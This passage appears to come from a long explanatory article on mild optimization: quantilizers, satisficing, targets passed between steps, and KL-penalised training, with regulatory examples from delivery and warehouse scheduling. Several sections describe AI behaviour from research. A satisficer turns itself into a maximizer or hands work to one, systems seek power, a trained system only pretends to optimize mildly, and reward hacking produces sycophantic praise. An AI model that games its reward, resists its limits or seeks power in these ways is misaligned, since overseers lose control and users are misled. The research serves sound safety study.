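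The reverse also holds. If we number a long series of random draws from D, about one in 2ⁿ of them falls in the top 1/2ⁿ, so a maximizer can usually name the first one that does with a number about n bits long. A quantilizer with q = 1/1,000 therefore performs roughly as well as a maximizer allowed ten bits. Even ten bits could be dangerous, because a short plan can be an instruction to run a dangerous program. Doubts about whether restricting a powerful system's output makes it safe also apply to quantilizers.

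The objection is right about scores, but two systems can get the same score with very different plans. If D consists of dispatchers' schedules, the maximizer's ten bits only let it choose among roughly 1,000 schedules that a dispatcher might have written. This is just best-of-n, with n at about 1,000. A schedule can win only if it turns up among the n draws, so:

P(a) ≤ n·D(a)

Best-of-10 therefore has the same tenfold limit as a quantilizer with q = 0.1, and engineers already know how to run it. But the limit rises with the number of draws, so at the 60,000 draws that Gao and colleagues reached, a rare harm could become 60,000 times as likely.

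A quantilizer can also delegate its task to a maximizer, since starting one is an easy way to do a job well. MIRI replies that people rarely do this, so a quantilizer that imitates them will rarely do it either. This reply was more convincing in 2016 than it is now, because people now routinely hand tasks to AI agents, and a base distribution drawn from their current work would include such delegation. Gillen accepts that a quantilizer might build a maximizer as its successor and suggests, as a best guess, penalizing plans that gain much more power than one would expect of the quantilizer.

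### How to choose q

A smaller q gives a better score but a weaker guarantee. Suppose the time that schedules save, compared with the dispatchers' average, is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2.5 minutes, and that the dispatchers' schedules do hidden harm equivalent to 0.2 minutes on average.

| q | Average minutes saved | Worst-case hidden cost | Guaranteed result |
|---|---|---|---|
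| 1 | 0 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| 0.2 | 3.5 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| 0.1 | 4.4 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| 0.01 | 6.7 | 20 | −13.3 |

The best guarantee comes from a q between 0.1 and 0.2. Lowering q to 0.01 would save about two more minutes but risk far more than that. This answer depends entirely on the 0.2 figure, though, and as Gillen says, designers don't know the hidden costs or how much cost is too much.

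Gillen proposes basing how hard a system optimizes on how reliable its proxy is known to be. The designer trains the proxy, a model of what people value, and tests it on examples held back from training. The results give a generalization bound, which is an upper limit on the model's average error in cases like those it has seen. The designer can use this limit to calculate how far the system may move from ordinary behaviour before the errors could outweigh the gains. The system may optimize harder as the model improves.

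If the tests limit the average gap between the proxy and the true value, the best strategy is exactly a quantilizer, as Taylor had shown years earlier. Gillen measures reliability differently, and in some of his examples the best strategy also excludes the highest-scoring options because their estimates are too noisy.

The calculation depends on how accurate the limit is. Gillen cites a theoretical limit of about 16% on the error of a program that reads handwritten digits, when its true error was estimated at 1.8%. If the platform above overestimated its hidden costs by the same factor of nine, the best guarantee would come from a q of about 0.7, which would give up most of the benefit. Testing on held-back examples usually gives tighter limits but, as Gillen acknowledges, can't cover situations that never occur in the data. He also expects that until models of human values get very good,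 his method would restrict a system so much that people would be tempted to bypass it. He warns that a system trained to optimize mildly might only pretend to do so.

A commenter on Gillen's post argued that almost any sensible way of restraining a system is optimal against some imagined adversary, so a proof of optimality doesn't show that quantilizing is the right restraint. The designer still has to argue that the adversary quantilizing is optimal against, which is limited to a fixed average harm under D, resembles the errors the system will actually meet. It does resemble a rare flood on an otherwise sound set of routes. But if a flaw shows up only in combinations of decisions, D must cover the whole combination for the resemblance to hold.

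### Drafting the clause

A regulator who wanted to replace the ban on the "strictest algorithm" with a quantilizer might write:

> For each rider's shift, the platform shall draw one schedule at random from the best-scoring tenth, measured against the schedules that salaried dispatchers in this city wrote between March and May.

Several parts of this sentence would need more detail. "Between March and May" fixes the base, so that the platform can't later replace it with its own output, but it leaves out winter, when ice may make a previously safe plan unsafe. "For each rider's shift" makes each shift a single decision. If the clause applied to each order instead, a rider with 30 orders would face 30 draws, and the limit on harmful combinations would disappear within hours. "Draw one" has to forbid drawing again, because a platform that drew 20 schedules from the top tenth and kept the fastest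 could make a harmful schedule up to 200 times as likely as it was under the dispatchers.

The clause doesn't have to name the score, because the k/q bound holds whatever score the software uses to rank schedules. The platform could therefore keep its formula secret. The regulator could even leave out the ranking and just forbid the platform to use any kind of schedule more than ten times as often as the dispatchers did.

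That version needs a definition of "kind", because two shifts are almost never identical, so an exact schedule usually has no past frequency. The clause might group shifts by their length, the number of orders a rider carries at once and the average speed they require. It would then limit how often the software uses long, crowded or hurried shifts. It would not limit trips through the flooded underpass unless it also grouped shifts by whether they use roads that flood.

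The clause's drafters also have to justify the choice of one tenth. If the dispatchers' schedules lead to one serious accident in every 10,000 shifts and the regulator will accept one in 2,000, then q must be at least 0.2.

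## Satisficing: aiming at a target and stopping

The economist Herbert Simon used the word "satisficing" in the 1950s for the way people search until they find something acceptable and then stop. For example, someone looking for a flat takes one that is affordable and near work, without viewing every flat in the city. Satisficing sets its target by what would be enough, whereas a quantilizer draws from the best-scoring fraction of ordinary behaviour, even if people would have been content with much less.

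Satisficing isn't always cautious, because a system with a target may take more risks when it falls short. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi, 2026) points to studies of foraging animals, which tend to prefer reliable food when they expect to get enough and variable food when they don't. Suppose a bird can visit a bush that always yields eight seeds or one that yields either none or 16. If it needs six seeds to survive the night, it should choose the first bush. If it needs ten, it should choose the second, because eight seeds won't be enough.

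### A cap, a threshold and an aspiration

There are at least three ways to build a satisficing system, and the resulting systems behave very differently. The page *Mild optimization* illustrates the first two with the operator who wants one car painted pink.

The first version caps the utility, the number the system assigns to an outcome. An outcome is worth 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise, so a second pink car adds nothing. But the system still maximizes its expected utility, which here equals the probability of success, and that probability never reaches 1, as with the system that keeps checking its 1,000 paperclips. It therefore ranks a plan with a 0.9999 probability of success above one with 0.999. If each inspection of the paint catches nine in ten of the remaining faults, another inspection always raises the probability, so the system always has a reason to make one. Painting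 every car within reach might raise it slightly more.

A penalty for effort would stop this. If each inspection lowered utility by 0.001, the system would stop at 0.999, because the next inspection would add only 0.0009. But the penalty would have to cover every kind of harm that extra effort might do, so the designer would still have to write a better objective.

The second version sets a threshold and accepts any plan whose expected utility is at least, say, 0.95. An ordinary paint job with a 0.96 chance of success passes, and so does a plan to take over every paint factory to reach 0.99999999. Which plan the system carries out depends on how it searches. If it tries simple plans first, it will probably pick the ordinary job, but if it ranks all the plans and takes the top one, it will pick the factory takeover.

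The third version gives the system an aspiration, a target that it tries to meet and not to exceed.

| Version | Rule | Ordinary plan (0.96) | Extreme plan (0.99999999) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capped utility | Highest probability of a pink car | Rejected | Chosen |
| Threshold | At least 0.95 | Allowed | Allowed |
| Aspiration | Between 0.95 and 0.97 | Allowed | Rejected |

Aspirations make more sense for quantities that can be too high as well as too low, such as a room's temperature or the pace of work in a warehouse. It is odd to want an upper limit on the probability that a paint job succeeds.

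### How a satisficer can become a maximizer

Stuart Armstrong put the best-known objection to thresholds into the title of a 2011 forum post, *Satisficers want to become maximisers*. The argument has four premises:

1. The system accepts any plan whose expected score reaches its threshold.
2. Its possible plans include rewriting its own decision rule or building another system.
3. A maximizer with the same abilities and the same score would expect to do at least as well as the satisficer, because it always takes the best option. Becoming a maximizer therefore passes the threshold whenever carrying on as a satisficer does.
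4. Building a maximizer is no harder than finding another acceptable plan.

If all four hold, the system may turn itself into a maximizer, and nothing in its rule counts against doing so. The word "want" is a little strong, since the threshold usually makes this plan acceptable but not preferable. It becomes the only acceptable plan if the system can't reach the threshold any other way.

The second premise fails if the system can't change its own program or create new ones, and the third can fail if people would switch off a maximizer on sight. But the argument matters even if a satisficer doesn't rewrite itself, because it can meet its target by handing the job to a maximizer. Suppose a hospital asks an AI agent for a nursing rota that leaves at most 5% of shifts uncovered. The easiest way to produce one is to call a standard solver, which returns the rota with the fewest uncovered shifts,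 however exhausting it is for the nurses. *Mild optimization* makes the same point about the steps of a system's reasoning, where taking the highest-ranked option is often as easy as taking a random good one.

The page distinguishes two properties of a decision rule. A rule is reflectively consistent if a system that uses it would approve of a successor with the same rule. It is reflectively stable if the system would also reject successors with other rules. A satisficer is consistent but not stable, because it would approve of a maximizer as its successor as well as another satisficer. It reliably stays mild only if it runs on fixed, known algorithms and builds nothing more complicated than a pocket calculator, which excludes any agent that writes software.

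A ban on building optimizers would be hard to define. Even a thermostat is a small optimizer, since it pushes a room towards a set temperature, and no obvious line separates installing a thermostat from building something dangerous.

### Why satisficers may seek power

A satisficer could also cause trouble without becoming a maximizer. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Alexander Turner and Prasad Tadepalli prove that many decision rules favour keeping options open under most objectives. In their simplest example, from the video game Pac-Man, a ghost kills Pac-Man if he turns left, but he can end up with either a cherry or an apple if he turns right.

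Suppose the three endings have utilities of 10, 5 and 0, in one of six possible orders. A maximizer picks the ending worth 10, and a satisficer with a threshold of 3 picks at random between the endings worth 10 and 5.

| Utility of dying | Number of orders | Maximizer survives | Satisficer survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | Never | Half the time |
| 5 | 2 | Always | Half the time |
| 0 | 2 | Always | Always |
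| Average | | Two-thirds | Two-thirds |

The averages match because both rules depend only on the utilities. Swapping the utilities of two endings also swaps how often the system picks them, so averaged over all six orders, it picks each ending a third of the time. Two of the three endings require survival, so it picks one of those two-thirds of the time. The threshold doesn't affect this average as long as at least one ending passes.

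The theorem covers decision rules that are retargetable, meaning that reassigning the utilities can redirect the choice from a smaller set of outcomes A to a larger set B. If B contains n copies of A, then for any utility function:

orders that favour B ≥ n × orders that favour A

If turning right led to 500 times as many endings as turning left, at least 500 times as many orders would favour turning right. Staying switched on and acquiring resources usually make more outcomes reachable, and the ability to reach more outcomes is roughly what the paper means by power. The theorem covers maximizers, satisficers, systems that take the best of k random options, systems that minimize utility, and quantilizers with a uniform base distribution.

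The result for satisficers assumes that they choose uniformly at random among the acceptable options. If the satisficer in the example checked the endings in a fixed order, starting with the ghost, it would die in four of the six cases. A designer could therefore make a system consider shutting down, or doing very little, before anything else.

In the theorem, "most" means most rearrangements of a utility function, with each counted equally. Developers don't choose objectives by rearranging utilities at random, so the theorem doesn't give the probability that a particular system will seek power. Turner and Tadepalli say that their results don't prove that people will build such systems, and they note that a system trained on a reward doesn't necessarily end up pursuing it.

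Ability matters too. DQN, an older game-playing program, never learned to leave the first room of the adventure game *Montezuma's Revenge*, so no choice of reward could send it elsewhere. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will be more retargetable, because developers value methods that can teach a system many tasks. If they are right, this tendency will grow as AI improves, and a lower threshold won't remove it.

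### Choosing among the plans that meet a target

Many different plans can hit a target, whereas a maximizer usually has one best plan or a few that are almost equivalent. SatisfIA, a research project on AI agents that don't maximize, proposes choosing among the plans that hit the target by general safety criteria, such as how much a plan changes the world, how unusual it is and how much ability it gives the agent to alter things drastically.

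This is also its designers' answer to the power-seeking theorem. The theorem applies to agents that consider only expected utility, so it doesn't cover one that also prefers plans that gather little power. The answer is sound, but it makes the agent's safety depend on those criteria. An agent that hit its target and chose among the remaining plans at random would have the same problem as the satisficer in Pac-Man. An agent that always took the plan with the best safety score would be maximizing again, as a low-impact system does.

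### Passing a target from one step to the next

The basic algorithm needs a model that predicts the results of each action. SatisfIA explains it with an agent that goes shopping for apples. The agent can stay at home, walk to the market or take the bus. Walking always works, but the bus arrives before closing time on two days out of three, and otherwise the agent returns with nothing. At the market, it buys either one or two packs of three apples.

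The agent first works backwards to find the lowest and highest average number of apples it could get from each point:

- at the market: 3 to 6
- if it walks: 3 to 6
- if it takes the bus: 2 to 4, which is two-thirds of 3 to 6
- if it stays at home: 0

Suppose its target is an average of 3 apples and its safety criteria favour the bus. The target lies halfway between the lowest and highest values for the bus. When the agent reaches the market, it sets a new target halfway along the market's range:

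new target = 3 + ½ × (6 − 3) = 4.5

The target has risen to 4.5 apples because the agent has to make up for the days when the bus is late. No purchase gives 4.5 apples, so the agent tosses a coin to decide whether to buy one pack or two. Over many days it averages ⅔ × 4.5 = 3 apples, as instructed.

Sometimes no single action fits. With a target of 1, staying at home gives too little and even the lowest value for the bus is too much. The agent then mixes the two. If the lower action gives L and the higher one gives H, it takes the higher one with probability:

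p = (target − L)/(H − L) = (1 − 0)/(2 − 0) = ½

If the bus arrives in time, the agent buys one pack, so it averages ½ × ⅔ × 3 = 1 apple.

The project proves that this method always meets the target on average if the model's predictions are correct and the target was within reach at the start. But individual outcomes can vary widely around that average. The agent that took the bus for 3 apples comes home with none, three or six, each on a third of days. Another agent that walks and buys one pack has exactly three every day, and both meet the target. The project gives a much worse example, in which an agent told to restore the average global temperature to its pre-industrial level chooses at random between causing an ice age and causing a runaway greenhouse effect, with the odds weighted to meet the target on average.

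A designer can discourage this by preferring actions after which the target hardly moves. Walking keeps it at 3, while the bus sends it to either 4.5 or 0. Another option is to use several targets at once, as Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) do in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*. One of their examples is an instruction to buy ten apples or oranges for at most one euro each. If o, a and c are the number of oranges, the number of apples and the total cost, the agent accepts any plan whose averages satisfy:

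o + a = 10 and c ≤ 10

With several quantities, the ranges become many-sided shapes, which are slow to calculate exactly. Dima and colleagues approximate them with simpler shapes whose corners are the results of a few reference plans. With two quantities, for example, these can be triangles. At each step the agent picks one action by its safety criteria and adds corrective actions that pull the averages back towards the target. It gives the action it picked as much probability as the target allows. They prove that this method also meets the target, assuming that the agent fully observes its world and that the world never returns to an earlier state.

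An aspiration partly answers Armstrong's objection. An ordinary apple-maximizer would bring home six apples, so building one would miss a target of three. However, the agent could still average three apples by building one on half the days and doing nothing on the others. It could also build a system that maximizes the accuracy of the count. To find its ranges, the basic algorithm also has to calculate what a maximizer would do, and with a target of six apples it would act the same way. SatisfIA's researchers want programmers to write the decision rule by hand, so that training can't change it. This rules out using a single large neural network for the whole agent, which is how most current language models work.

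### Thresholds in language models

A different approach adds thresholds to an existing language model. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) describes SITAlign, which leaves the model as it is and influences its choice of words while it writes. At each step the program considers ten likely next tokens (words or parts of words). It samples ways of continuing the answer from each and uses reward models to estimate how helpful and how harmless the finished answer would be. It then adjusts the odds of each token to solve roughly this problem:

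maximize expected helpfulness − penalty for departing from the original model

subject to expected harmlessness ≥ threshold

To find a sensible threshold, the researchers had a small model with seven billion parameters write 20 answers to each of a set of test prompts. A reward model scored each answer's harmlessness from −36 to 0, and GPT-4 separately judged whether the answer was harmless. GPT-4 rated more than 90% of the answers that scored −12 or higher as harmless, so the researchers saw little reason to push the score higher.

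They then compared SITAlign with a method that maximizes a weighted sum of both qualities. GPT-4 judged how often each method's answers were at least as good as the original model's. SITAlign did 22.3% better on helpfulness, and about 10% better in a second test where the threshold applied to humour instead of harmlessness. The maximizing method did better on the qualities with thresholds. SITAlign therefore gained helpfulness partly by accepting less harmlessness, which is worthwhile only if the threshold is set at the right level.

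At a threshold of −12, GPT-4 still judged up to one in ten of the acceptable answers harmful. The threshold also applies to an average, so a very safe continuation can offset a dangerous one. When the researchers raised the threshold, harmlessness improved slightly and then levelled off, while helpfulness fell.

SITAlign satisfices only on the secondary quality. Like the designs that treat safety as a hard constraint, it still maximizes its main objective, apart from the penalty for departing from the original model. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* leaves open whether satisficing reduces over-optimization.

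### Holding a quantity steady

It would be much simpler to tell a language model the target and trust it to stop. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested this approach with Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. Each model played four simple number games, with ten runs of 100 steps per game. At every step, it saw the rules, the current state and the full history of its actions and rewards.

| Game | What the model had to do |
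|---|---|
| One target | Keep a drifting quantity within 10 units of a set point |
| Two targets | Do the same for two independent quantities |
| Harvest | Take from a stock that regrows faster when it is fuller |
| Balance | Build up two totals evenly, adding at most 10 units per step |

The first game is typical. The quantity changes randomly by −5 to +3 units each step, so it falls by one unit on average and the model has to add about one. Each unit added earns one point. If the quantity is more than 10 units from its set point, the model loses 10 points for every unit of the gap. When the quantity is 15 units too high, adding another five earns 5 points, but the penalty is already 150 points per step.

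Overdoing it was a losing strategy in the other games too. In the harvest game, a full stock of 20 units regrows fast enough for a model to take five at every step indefinitely, or about 500 over 100 steps. If it took all 20 at once, only one unit would regrow at each step, and it would end with 119. In the balance game, a model that put everything into one total for ten steps would then be earning about 5 points per step and losing about 50.

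In their summary of *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes on Biologically and Economically aligned AI safety*, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta report that both models largely succeeded with one target. With two targets, both systematically failed by pushing one quantity far past its set point. One model added more at each step than at the step before. Sometimes a model stopped correcting one of the quantities altogether, although the two were independent. In the balance game, both models often put everything into one total and ignored the other. An explicit hint to balance the totals helped a lot, but some runs still failed.

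In the harvest game, GPT-4o mini failed by taking too little, and the other model failed by taking too much, though it never used up the stock.

The failures often came after dozens of sensible steps, and the models usually didn't recover. Pihlakas and colleagues suggest that a model may start copying its own recent actions instead of responding to the current numbers. If it has just added 3, 4 and 5 units, it may add 6 next because that continues the pattern. They also suggest that models fall back on maximizing when they are confused. The experiments can't distinguish between these explanations.

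The researchers found the patterns by reading the logs, and ten runs per game is a small sample. Both models were small and cheap even by 2024 standards, so the results are weak evidence of how often the best current models would fail. They are still a good reason to run long tests, because a check that covered only the first ten steps would have passed many of the runs that later failed.

### Writing a target into a rule

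Suppose a warehouse company promises a union that its scheduling software will aim for 100 parcels per packer per hour. If the promise means "at least 100", the software may plan for 180. The target needs an upper limit too, as in a range of 90 to 110. When a rule sets only one limit on what a maximizer is pursuing, the maximizer will tend to go exactly to that limit. If a delivery platform must give riders at least 30 minutes per trip and wants speed, it will give them exactly 30, so the minimum has to be long enough for an ordinary trip, not just an easy one.

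The promise also has to define the average. A plan for 160 parcels an hour in the morning and 40 in the afternoon averages 100, and so does a plan that gives one packer 150 and another 50. If the union wants a steady pace, the range has to apply to each packer in each hour.

The company may have promised its customers that parcels will leave the same day. If the software's task is to ensure this, its objective is capped, but it will still keep calling in extra staff to raise the chance of success from 99.9% to 99.99%. The rule could set the target at 98% and give the software no credit for exceeding it.

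Many schedules will satisfy all of this, and unless the rule specifies how to choose among them, the company can pick the cheapest, which might have the most split shifts. The rule could require the software to prefer the schedule closest to last month's. It should also apply to the final schedule, whichever program produced it, so that the company can't avoid the rule by using an outside solver.

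The rule also has to cover days when the target is impossible to meet. Twenty packers working eight hours at 110 parcels an hour can handle 17,600 parcels. If 24,000 orders arrive on a day in December, the warehouse has to either change the pace or break the same-day promise, and the rule should specify which.

Shinriki and colleagues show what can happen to a learning system when nobody lowers an impossible target. Their system repeatedly chooses among options and values each one as:

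value = share of past choices × (average result − target)

Suppose one option succeeds 60% of the time, another 40%, and the target is 80%. Both options fall short of the target, so both values are negative, and the less often the system has tried an option, the closer its value is to zero. The system therefore keeps returning to the neglected option and never settles on one. In the long run it chooses the worse option a third of the time, because that is where the two values balance (⅓ × 0.4 = ⅔ × 0.2). In simulations, adjusting the target based on the results reduced the losses.

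With a target of 50%, the same system chooses the better option, because only that option passes. Whenever the target falls between the best and second-best options, satisficing gives the same result as maximizing. In the warehouse, if the fastest schedule manages 109 parcels an hour and the next fastest 105, a minimum of 107 forces the company to use the fastest. The rule therefore has to specify who may raise the target as well as who may lower it. If the company can reset the range each month to match its best recent shift, the pace will keep rising, as it did for China's delivery riders.

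## Penalising distance from a reference model

Developers usually train a chatbot first to imitate text and then, through reinforcement learning, to give answers that a reward model scores highly. Many developers keep a frozen copy of the model from the start of reinforcement learning, called the reference model, and subtract a penalty from the score when the new model's answers drift away from the copy's. The penalty discourages the model from drifting far to get a higher score but, unlike satisficing, doesn't limit the score it aims for. This penalty is the only form of mild optimization in wide commercial use.

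### Reward minus distance

For a given prompt, let π(y) be the probability that the model in training writes answer y, let π₀(y) be the reference model's probability, and let r(y) be the reward. Training tries to maximize:

average r(y) − β·KL, where KL = Σ π(y)·log(π(y)/π₀(y))

The KL divergence is the average, over the answers the new model writes, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each answer has become. If the new model keeps only a tenth of the reference model's answers and writes each of them ten times as often, the divergence is log 10, or about 2.3 nats. The coefficient β is the amount of reward subtracted for each nat.

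The problem has an exact solution, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives in a few lines. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't raise the total, so r(y) − β·log(π(y)/π₀(y)) must be the same for every answer. Rearranging gives:

π(y) = π₀(y)·exp(r(y)/β)/Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose somebody asks a chatbot what it thinks of their poem. The reference model has three possible replies, and the reward model, which learned from people who like compliments, scores them 0, 1 and 4.

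| | Honest criticism (0) | Warm praise (1) | "A masterpiece" (4) | Distance in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 70% | 29% | 1% | 0 |
| β = 4 | 64% | 34% | 2% | 0.01 |
| β = 1 | 34% | 39% | 27% | 0.75 |
| β = 0.5 | 2% | 7% | 91% | 3.9 |

At β = 4 training barely changes the model, and at β = 0.5 the model calls every poet a genius. The useful settings lie in between, but the formula can't be used to find them because it contains only the proxy's scores.

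In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret the solution as an updated belief. The reference model supplies the prior over plausible text, and the reward acts as evidence. They show that maximizing the penalised reward is the same as minimizing the model's distance from this solution. The formula describes the solution that training moves toward, which a real run never quite reaches.

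An answer that the reference model would never write keeps a probability of zero, whatever its reward. If the highest and lowest possible rewards differ by R, no other answer can become more than exp(R/β) times as likely as under the reference model. For the poem, that limit is about 55 times at β = 1 and 3,000 times at β = 0.5. If rewards have no upper limit, the increase can be arbitrarily large.

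### How far best-of-n moves

Best-of-n has no β, but its distance from the reference model is easy to calculate. Rank each answer by the share u of the reference model's answers that it beats. Keeping the best of n draws makes an answer at rank u about n·uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely as before. Averaging the logarithm of that factor over the answers that win gives:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 16, the distance is 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.8 nats. It rises to 5.9 nats for 1,000 draws and 10 nats for 60,000.

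Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula is only an upper limit, though researchers had treated it as exact for years. In their counterexample, a model gives two answers with equal probability and the reward favours one of them. With 16 draws, the model gives the favoured answer almost every time. It is then about log 2, or 0.69 nats, from the reference model, and more draws cannot take it beyond log 2, although the formula keeps growing. The formula is nearly exact when each answer is so unlikely that draws rarely repeat, which is normal for long answers.

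Beirami and colleagues also show that, when the reward model's scores decide the winner, the best of n draws beats a single draw at most n/(n + 1) of the time, which is 94% for 16 draws and 99.9% for a thousand. By this measure, draws beyond the first few dozen add little, but they steadily increase the chance that a rare answer the reward model scores far too highly will be drawn and selected.

### The 2022 over-optimization experiments

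The classic measurements are those of Gao and colleagues, described earlier. Their "gold" reward model, which stood in for human judges, had six billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The proxy models had between three million and three billion parameters and were trained on the gold model's comparisons of 100,000 pairs of answers.

With reinforcement learning, the gold score followed a different curve from the one for best-of-n:

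R = d·(a − b·log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. The curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and falls back to zero at d = exp(a/b), so it peaks at about 37% of that distance. For best-of-n, the peak is at 50%. The researchers note that the formula probably fails very close to the starting point.

Larger proxies and more comparisons gave higher gold scores. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A language model with six billion parameters gained less from the training than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance. One might have expected the more capable model to find the proxy's mistakes sooner.

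Adding a KL penalty raised the proxy score a model earned at a given distance from the reference model, but not its gold score. The gold score depended only on the distance, so the penalty worked like stopping the training early. Gao and colleagues therefore set β to zero in all their other reinforcement learning runs, though they warn that the result may be sensitive to other training settings.

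If that result holds in general, a developer can get the same protection by watching the distance and stopping in time. Raising the peak requires a better reward. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) take this approach in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, without an explicit KL penalty. They assume that the reward model's scores may be wrong by up to a fixed amount on each prompt, and look for the model with the smallest worst-case regret. Regret is the gap between the model's result and the best result possible for somebody who knew the true scores. In practice, their method adds a bonus to the reward during training. Its gold score peaked at 1.43, compared with 1.27 and 1.20 for two standard training algorithms. A more pessimistic method, which prepares for the worst possible scores instead of the worst regret, reached only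 0.79, so the wrong kind of caution can reduce the gold score more than over-optimization does.

### Why 2.3 nats can be safe or dangerous

One weakness of KL divergence as a safety limit is that it is an average. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 has a KL divergence of 2.3 nats from its base distribution and can make no event more than ten times as likely, so an event with a chance of 1 in 10,000 rises to at most 1 in 1,000. A rule that only capped KL divergence at 2.3 nats would allow a far larger increase.

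Suppose a model raises the probability of one event from p₀ to p and otherwise behaves like the reference model. Its distance is:

KL = p·log(p/p₀) + (1 − p)·log((1 − p)/(1 − p₀))

If p₀ is 1 in 10,000, this reaches 2.3 nats when p is about 32%. A model at the same distance as the quantilizer can therefore cause the event more than 300 times as often as the quantilizer can.

The event has become 3,180 times as likely, which adds log 3,180, or 8.1 nats, to the distance each time it happens. It happens in only 32% of answers, so it adds about 2.6 nats to the average. The other 68% have become slightly less likely than before, which subtracts 0.3 nats. Because the amount added per occurrence grows only with the logarithm, making the event rarer to begin with does not help much. An event with an initial chance of one in a million can still reach 20%.

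Training would produce such a model only if the proxy scored the event well above everything else. If all the ordinary answers score the same, the solution for π(y) implies that the event must score about 8.4β higher. When β is 1, that is 8.4 points of reward, and a sensible reward model might never be wrong by that much. When β is 0.1, an error of about 0.84 points is enough.

### Errors with heavy tails

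In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study KL penalties when the proxy's error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error larger than t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows. They prove that a model can then earn an arbitrarily high average proxy score while staying arbitrarily close to the reference model.

Their construction takes a threshold t and raises the probability of scores above it to c/t. Since each of these scores is worth at least t, the average rises by roughly c. Suppose the reference model's chance of a score above t is 1/t³, and somebody wants to add 10 points to the average:

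| Threshold t | Reference model's chance | New chance | Distance in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 10% | 1.06 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1% | 0.15 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a billion billion | 0.001% | 0.0003 |

In the last row, the model behaves like the reference model 99,999 times out of 100,000, and the other time it writes an answer whose score is far too high. Its average reward rises sharply and its KL divergence is almost zero, but users would notice no improvement. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's terms, this is the weak form of Goodhart's law, though it becomes harmful if the overrated answer is dangerous.

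The result reverses when the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality. Kwa and colleagues prove that relaxing the penalty then raises true quality without limit, if quality has no upper bound. Whether relaxing the penalty helps in practice therefore depends on which kind of error real reward models make.

The researchers tested two public reward models on 30,000 random strings of tokens and 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model, and most of the results looked light-tailed. They also searched for strings with unusually high scores. The best one scored 2.2, against an average of 0.3, but the chat model was so unlikely to write it that a model producing it 1% of the time would be 13 nats from the chat model and gain less than 0.03 points on average. This is reassuring about those two reward models, but both are small by current standards, and the search covered a tiny part of the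 more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings.

If the reward's errors are light-tailed and independent of an answer's quality, over-optimization shouldn't happen, yet Gao and colleagues measured it. Kwa and colleagues think the errors are not independent, because whatever earns an answer undeserved points may also make it worse, as when a chatbot pads its answers to look thorough. They conclude that the KL penalty can't by itself explain how well this kind of training has worked.

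Capping the reward removes the heavy tail, and a cap may do no damage where the reward is an artificial score. But it is a poor remedy for some tasks, such as share trading, where a program with capped rewards would get the same reward whether it lost a lot of money or all of it.

### Stricter measures of distance

Another remedy is to measure distance in a way that charges more for large increases. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, use the Rényi divergence:

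D = log(Σ π₀(y)·(π(y)/π₀(y))^α)/(α − 1)

As α approaches 1, this becomes the KL divergence. A larger α gives more weight to the answers whose probability has risen most. As α approaches infinity, only the largest increase counts, which is the quantity a quantilizer caps.

The best model within a Rényi budget also looks different. Zhang and colleagues show that it drops every answer whose reward is below some threshold t and multiplies the probability of the others by an amount proportional to:

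(r(y) − t)^(1/(α − 1))

A KL penalty multiplies the reference model's probabilities by an exponential of the reward, which becomes huge when one answer has an enormous score. With an α-divergence penalty at α = 2, the factor grows only linearly with the amount by which the reward exceeds a threshold. At α = 11 it grows as the tenth root of that amount, so an answer has to exceed the threshold by 1,024 times as much to get twice the boost. As α grows further, the exponent approaches zero and every answer above the threshold gets the same boost. The model is then a quantilizer, which puts quantilizing at the opposite end of this family of methods from KL-regularized training.

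Close to the KL end is the chi-squared divergence, which carries the same information as the Rényi divergence with α = 2:

χ² = Σ π(y)²/π₀(y) − 1

A quantilizer with q = 0.1 has a largest increase of 10, a chi-squared divergence of 9 and a KL divergence of 2.3 nats. If a rule used one of these numbers as its only limit, a rare event could become this common:

| Reference model's chance | Largest increase of 10 | χ² of 9 | KL of 2.3 nats |
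|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10% | 31% | 64% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 3% | 32% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.3% | 20% |

Under the chi-squared limit, an event that starts out a hundred times rarer ends up about ten times rarer.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, give a further argument for the chi-squared penalty. They call a proxy reasonable if it correlates with the true reward over the reference model's ordinary behaviour, and they prove that the correlation determines how far a system can safely go. If ρ is the correlation and gains are counted in standard deviations, then:

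true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √(1 − ρ²)·√χ²)/ρ

For example, choosing from the best tenth of a normal distribution raises the proxy by 1.75 standard deviations and has a chi-squared divergence of 9. The true gain is then at least 0.5 if ρ is 0.9, but the guarantee falls slightly below zero if ρ is 0.8. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), which builds on work by Laidlaw and colleagues, reports that they therefore set the strength of the penalty at σ√(1 − ρ²), where σ is the spread of the proxy's scores. This improves on picking β by trial and error, because people can estimate ρ by rating a sample of ordinary answers.

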